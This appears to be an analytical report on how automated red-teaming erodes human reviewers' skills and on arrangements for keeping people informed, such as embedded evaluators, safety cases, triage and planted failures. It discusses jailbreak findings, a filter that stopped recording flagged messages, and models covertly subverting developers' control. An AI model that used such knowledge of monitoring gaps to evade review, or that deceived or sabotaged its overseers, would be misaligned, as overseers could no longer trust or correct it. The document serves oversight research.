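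The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner. That difference could be chance, though four people ran out of time on the second task, all of them in the group without AI.

The gap was largest on debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to resolve them alone. Some of those errors were hard to fix without understanding the ideas the quiz tested. Diagnosing a red-team finding is much like debugging, so this is probably the most relevant part of the result.

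The trial covered only one library and about an hour of work, and the quiz came minutes after the tasks. It also didn't test help from a person. A colleague who supplies every answer might do just as much harm.

Some people in the AI group learned well. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted them by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
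|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

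The people in the top three rows did about as well as the group without AI, or better. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, so the thinking seems to have mattered more than the extra time. These groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so it may be that people who ask good questions learn more whatever tools they have. Anthropic doesn't claim the approach caused the scores.

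Still, the pattern suggests how to write red-team reports that teach their readers something. A reader who is simply given the cause and the fix is in much the same position as the programmers who had the assistant write everything. In the Faroese case, the report could first show that the chatbot also answered the English question once an engineer switched off the filter. The reader could then work out what that implies before seeing the AI's diagnosis, and ask why the AI had rejected other explanations. This would take longer to read, and the trial is only indirect evidence that it would work.

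Offering explanations on request may not be enough. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the two groups did about equally well, although the agent's users had better code to start from.

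Agent users who approved its changes file by file scored 78% on comprehension, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. But the file-by-file reviewers had also known more at the start, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged only 64%, perhaps because people tend to ask for an explanation when they are already lost. The nine who gave their instructions in technical terms averaged 74%.

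Both experiments used older models. Newer agents require less input from their users, so the losses could well be larger today. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people can use an agent without thinking of good questions.

It may also be hard to get people to practise without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after an explicit warning.

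### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested how far radiologists would follow wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

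Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of those errors the radiologists would have made alone. A system that was wrong in 30% of cases would also be far worse than the ones hospitals use.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 mammography cases alone, then again with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. The tool had missed 14 cancers in the set. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers alone and 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that the readers also examined those images slightly less thoroughly with the tool.

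This is deference rather than lost skill, because the same people had found most of those cancers weeks before. The tool's false alarms did not mislead them in the same way. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had flagged, compared with 21% when reading alone. Security analysts behaved similarly in Microsoft's phishing trial, where they were careless mainly about emails the agent had cleared.

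Experience seems to protect people from deferring to AI when it is wrong, though how much depends on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI pointed to a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. People who never learn a task properly may therefore be the most likely to defer to AI. If an AI red team hires beginners and gives them a judge model on their first day, they may never learn the task properly and may defer to the model when it is wrong.

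Warning people about AI errors may not be enough to prevent this. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that teaching users how a system reasons could help. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received wrong advice from a language model on half of their cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. The review also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

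### People who improved with AI

People who have used AI assistance can also perform better later, when they work alone. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than conventionally trained doctors. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the result. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons besides AI.

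Competitive programmers practise with AI but compete without it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked in practice records for signs of AI help, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer rapid corrections. Among newer programmers who reached the ICPC, an international university contest, those whose records shifted further towards these signs tended to do better without AI. But someone who was improving for other reasons would leave similar records. Yao also thinks that qualifying for the contest screens out people who let AI do their practice for them. The result therefore suggests that some people learn well with AI, but gives little evidence of how many don't.

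### Skills people can afford to lose

One student in the web game experiment asked, "What's the point of learning all this" when AI can build it for you? There may be little point in learning some skills. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because a web search or an AI query can easily correct syntax mistakes.

The argument can also apply where lives are at stake. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. They also did 44% less reading, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common than with standard reading. It would be hard to justify giving up those benefits just to keep radiologists in practice.

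A skill is safe to lose only if the AI does the job at least as well as people did and is available whenever they need it. People must also not need the skill for any other task, and someone must be able to tell if the AI stops working well. The Polish centres may not have met even the first condition, since detection with AI was no better than it had been before they introduced it.

The argument that people can let a skill go because AI is reliable becomes circular when the skill is checking the AI. A company knows its judge model is reliable only because people who could judge a chatbot's answers once compared their verdicts with the model's. If nobody at the company can still make that comparison, it is depending on an old result, which may not hold for the next chatbot.

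A good reply is that only a few people need to be able to check the AI's work. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, it missed two-thirds of cases, and the doctors who used it could not notice because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. Outside evaluators found the problem by comparing the model's predictions with the records of 38,455 hospital stays. Keeping every doctor's diagnostic skills sharp would not have exposed it.

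However, those evaluators had records of which patients developed sepsis. Red teams sometimes have an equivalent, such as a log showing whether an agent published a malicious package. They have no such record of whether an answer in Faroese is a recipe or a safety warning, or of why a model deceived someone. Somebody has to judge these cases, and a second AI model may miss the same things as the first.

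Sánchez suggests that a doctor can quickly check a spot that AI has marked on an image, but that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. That would help explain a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult cases, while doctors scored 76% if they could consult it and 74% if they couldn't. An AI agent's explanation of a red-team finding is more like a written diagnosis than a marked spot.

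A red team could probably let most of its analysts forget how to write jailbreaks, as long as some of them can still diagnose failures. But analysts may learn to diagnose failures by writing jailbreaks, just as the programmers without AI seem to have learned debugging from their own errors. It is similarly unclear whether beginners in security operations centres need to triage alerts by hand.

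## Arrangements meant to keep people informed while testing is automated

AI developers are trying several ways to keep people informed while machines do most of the testing. All of them can fail if the person who signs off on a result lacks the time, skill or access to judge it, because the signature then adds delay and false assurance. This can easily happen, as it did when reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments. A reviewer's approval is useful only if the reviewer would probably have noticed a problem and could have acted on it.

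### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help criminals or is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can instead examine the material and publish their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that METR's six people can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

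The redactions can be extensive. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This wasn't red teaming, but it shows what outside readers can do with inside access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

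METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement where it mattered most. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had warned of this about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that outsiders can't tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one if they see only a verdict.

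METR has disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence that its approval means something. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure of this in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Someone with only the public version could not have known how close that figure was to 2.

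This arrangement mainly protects against missed or misread findings. It could also help identify causes, because METR can question the engineers who built a system. It does little for the skills of Anthropic's own staff, who could stop reading findings while METR's people get better at it. Six visitors also can't read much of what a large developer produces, and METR had AI agents do most of the reading in the Hugging Face investigation.

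Anthropic also plans a much larger programme with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and an evaluator that depends on its client for income has a reason to approve the client's systems. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

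### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms improve on those it described a year earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), under which assessors needed the company's written approval to publish anything. They are still narrower than METR's terms at Anthropic. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the agreements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

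| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
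| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

METR's assignment is the most direct attempt to recover missed findings, because METR can search one training run for whatever it thinks OpenAI overlooked. Transluce's assignment is closer to checking the judge model. If an internal test for deception mostly measures something else, people need to reinterpret every score it has produced.

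The rule about employees' statements could make causes harder to report. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that the filter on the Faroese-speaking chatbot works only in English. The assessor could confirm this with a simple test and publish the result. The engineer's explanation of why the company chose that filter would be much harder to confirm independently. If OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

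The restriction on what Transluce can say publicly about internal models may matter more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased OpenAI model, it could include the problem in its full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it could not tell the public.

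Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, and says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also have far more transcripts than its staff could read closely in six weeks. Six people from Apollo will have four months. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. None of the four assessors has reported yet, so there is no evidence of what they will catch. Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

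### Written arguments for safety

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safety cases and the reviews a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and then to release.

The four claims that Apollo will test for OpenAI give an idea of what such an argument contains:

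- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These claims depend on one another. If the last one is false, clean test results and a clean record of internal use are much weaker evidence, because models might have planned subversion without anyone noticing. A dashboard of attack success rates wouldn't show this weakness.

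Written arguments are probably the best of these arrangements for preserving knowledge of causes. If engineers had to argue that their chatbot won't explain in any language how to make poisonous gas, they would have to say what prevents it. To support a claim that the model itself refuses, they would need to test it with the filter off, which would reveal that the English-only filter had been blocking the answers.

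However, a company could write the argument badly, and an AI model could draft a persuasive one in minutes. The most useful evidence comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which are similar documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of the company's tests of autonomous work to measure. Anthropic therefore judged the model's abilities, and so the risk, mainly from a survey of 16 staff. An outside reader can find such a weak point quickly if the argument is written down.

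In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit catastrophic sabotage. It agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. METR wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. OpenAI's reviewers will have to judge a model before release, without that evidence.

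Cotra's more basic objection is that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify. Cotra would rather have investigators propose their own hypotheses and collect evidence than check a company's argument line by line. That seems right for questions nobody understands well, but it is less persuasive for the chatbot's filter, where the claim is precise and an engineer can test it in an afternoon.

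METR's reviews suggest that a written argument is useful when a skilled reader has time to look for flaws in it. They don't show that OpenAI's internal reviewers will have that time, or be able to hold back a model their colleagues want to use. OpenAI could provide some evidence by publishing how often its internal reviews delay a model, restrict its use or require more tests.

### Auditors by December 31

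On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

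The companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what good controls are. The dates also don't determine how many findings an auditor must read, whether the auditor can see failed tests as well as passed ones, or what happens if the auditor objects. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which covers a wide range of work. OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible. A company could therefore meet the deadline with a careful study of one training run, or with an auditor who only confirms that a testing procedure exists.

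Sign-off from an auditor of the second kind would clearly be empty. The auditor could truthfully certify that a company tests every model, grades every answer and retrains on every failure, without noticing that the judge model can't read Faroese. The public would probably take the certificate to mean more than it did.

The deadlines may help by creating demand for people who can read findings. Six large companies all need auditors at once, which may persuade more people to learn the work and more organisations to train them. In the short run, the deadlines could instead stretch a small group of experts over more clients. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes's summary, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's access that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

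### Dividing an audit between people and AI

Most red-team work will happen without METR present, so how a developer divides ordinary testing between people and machines also matters. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested one way to divide it. Over four months, they held 15 sessions with three practitioners who audit AI systems for online shops, and used the sessions to decide which tasks to automate, which to assist and which to leave to people.

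In the resulting system, one AI agent suggests attacks, another flags possible failures, and a third drafts the report. A person chooses what to try, decides what counts as a failure, and approves what goes into the report. A fourth agent combines the reports from many sessions for the specialists who decide how to respond.

Seventy-one people tested a conversational shopping assistant both with and without the AI agents. The average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% without the agents to 14.2% with them, and individual auditors tried a broader range of attacks. The agents' suggestions introduced people to strategies they hadn't known but could also narrow what they tried next.

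The later stages went less well. Auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. The design had reserved the final judgement for them, but many seem to have left it to the AI. Some of those assessments were presumably correct, so accepting them wasn't always a mistake. But the specialists who received the reports would have had trouble telling whether an auditor had thought an assessment through before accepting it.

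The experiment compared people alone with people and AI together. It didn't test AI alone, so it can't show how much the people contributed to the 14.2%. A useful follow-up would have auditors record their own verdict before seeing the AI's. This would probably help, because security analysts and radiologists both did much better on cases the AI got wrong when they hadn't seen its answer, but it would save less time.

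Park and colleagues also interviewed four specialists who would have to act on such reports. The specialists wanted to know what the auditors had covered and how they had produced each finding, and they wanted to repeat a successful attack after a fix. They also wanted someone to evaluate the auditing agents themselves. Four is a small sample, but an engineer would need much the same things to trace the Faroese failure to its filter.

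Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) take nearly the opposite view of interpretation in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. They work for Dreadnode, whose software the paper describes. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and an agent chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack and 450 ways of rewording or disguising a prompt. The agent then runs the attacks, grades the severity of each result, matches the findings to published security standards and produces a report. They claim this reduces weeks of work to hours, and they count freedom from "manual result interpretation" among the benefits.

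Their complaint is reasonable. Operators spend much of their time writing code to connect attacks with graders and sorting through raw output files. Most of this work teaches them little about the target, just as copying values between browser tabs taught the university's security analysts little. Without it, operators could spend the time on the results that matter.

Their evidence concerns speed and success, though. In a case study, the system attacked Meta's Llama Scout model and succeeded about 85% of the time without anyone writing code. In one finding in the paper's appendix, the model gave a recipe for making lethal gas from household chemicals. The automatic report can grade that answer as severe and list the standards it violates, but an engineer still needs to know why the model gave it. One case study can't show whether operators who skip manual interpretation would find out the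 reason, or whether they would still know how to after a year of reading dashboards. The system does include a stage for human review, which a customer could use to preserve those skills.

The success rates of 14.2% and 85% do not show which approach is better, because the targets, attacks and definitions of success were all different.

### Sending selected cases to people

Triage saves the most human time of these arrangements. Software examines everything and sends people only the cases it finds suspicious or difficult. Anthropic does something similar in its pre-release tests, where Claude models grade the answers and people review some of them to check accuracy.

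For a time, roughly 50,000 Anthropic contractors who gave feedback on Claude could use it without its biological and chemical weapons filters, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, the setting that stopped the filters from blocking a message also stopped them from recording it, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Any human reviewers waiting for alerts would have seen an empty queue, just as they would have if the system were safe.

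Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. After it set aside red-teaming work, people checked the remaining 62 conversations with high-risk flags and found no case in which Claude had given an attacker useful help. At five minutes each, those conversations would take about five hours to read.

The result depends on Sonnet's selection. If Sonnet missed a coded request in an unfamiliar language, nobody read it. A developer can estimate how often this happens by having people read a random sample of what the software passed. As with Anthropic's transcripts, though, such a sample will almost never contain a very rare failure. The developer could improve the odds of finding one by adding cases on which two judge models disagree, or answers in languages where the judge has done badly before.

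Triage can protect against missed findings, but it adds to knowledge of causes only if reviewers have time to investigate. A reviewer who gets 62 conversations a week can ask why each one happened, while one who gets 62 an hour can do little more than agree or disagree with the flag. Triage could improve reviewers' skill by showing them more difficult cases than they would see by reading at random, but it could also weaken their sense of what ordinary behaviour looks like, which analysts in security operations centres learn from repetition.

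### Planting known failures

Airports use a method called threat image projection to check whether screeners are still looking. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then shows the screener whether they caught the fake. This gives screeners something to find and supervisors a record of each screener's performance.

The reason for doing this is that people often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners.

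Telling people to be careful is unlikely to fix this. In further experiments, reported in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) concluded that people had become less willing to report a target, not less able to see one. Several attempts to correct this failed. Short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback did help, and the improvement carried over to later periods in which targets were rare.

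A red team could do the same with old findings by mixing transcripts of known failures into a reviewer's queue, some of them labelled "harmless" by the judge model, and revealing the answers afterwards. This is the most direct test of empty sign-off, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will fail. The test needs a fair number of cases to measure the catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted failures has a catch rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 90 out of 100, it narrows to about 82% to 95%.

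Reading transcripts differs from looking at X-rays because a reviewer may have to follow an agent's reasoning for hours, so planted cases could be more complex too. If the team plants an old failure whose cause it already knows, it can ask the reviewer to diagnose the failure as well as spot it. That would give reviewers practice at diagnosis, the skill most at risk, just as airlines are supposed to give pilots practice at flying by hand.

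The main drawback of planting old failures for reviewers to find is that skilled people spend time on problems already solved. Someone must also remove the planted cases before they reach the training data or the published success rates. Reviewers may learn to recognise old failures by their style. If a team plants only familiar jailbreaks, it will measure how alert reviewers are to those, but new failures will be harder to spot.

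### Competitions and outside experts

Companies can also keep inviting people to attack their systems. Park and colleagues describe an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from several companies. These events are still worth holding because a third of the attack strategies in Anthropic's sample came only from people. They no longer make sense as a way to collect as many successful attacks as possible, since Anvil and GPT-Red outperform people at that.

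Competitions, which the organisers pay for, help people outside the companies maintain some attacking skills. They do less to help people understand why attacks work, because they usually reward only successful attacks. Organisers could offer part of the prize for the best explanation of why someone else's attack worked, and the company could test the proposed explanations. The competition would then also produce information that is harder to get from an automated attacker.

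Experts can contribute judgement even if they find no new attack. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology specialists a version of the model that refuses nothing. The specialists tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone with their training compared with a novice. Those scores concern severity, which a judge model can't determine from the policy's prohibitions alone.

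Outside experts have also changed how OpenAI tests. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a criminal could make them. It asked outside assessors to criticise its method over several weeks rather than repeat the experiment themselves. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This record is evidence that the assessors did more than approve the procedure.

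Contestants don't usually approve anything, so the objection about empty sign-off applies to them only indirectly. But a company may still advertise that hundreds of people attacked its model and few succeeded. This is weak reassurance if most of them had only a weekend, little experience and no access to the classifiers' scores, and readers can't tell any of this from the number of participants.
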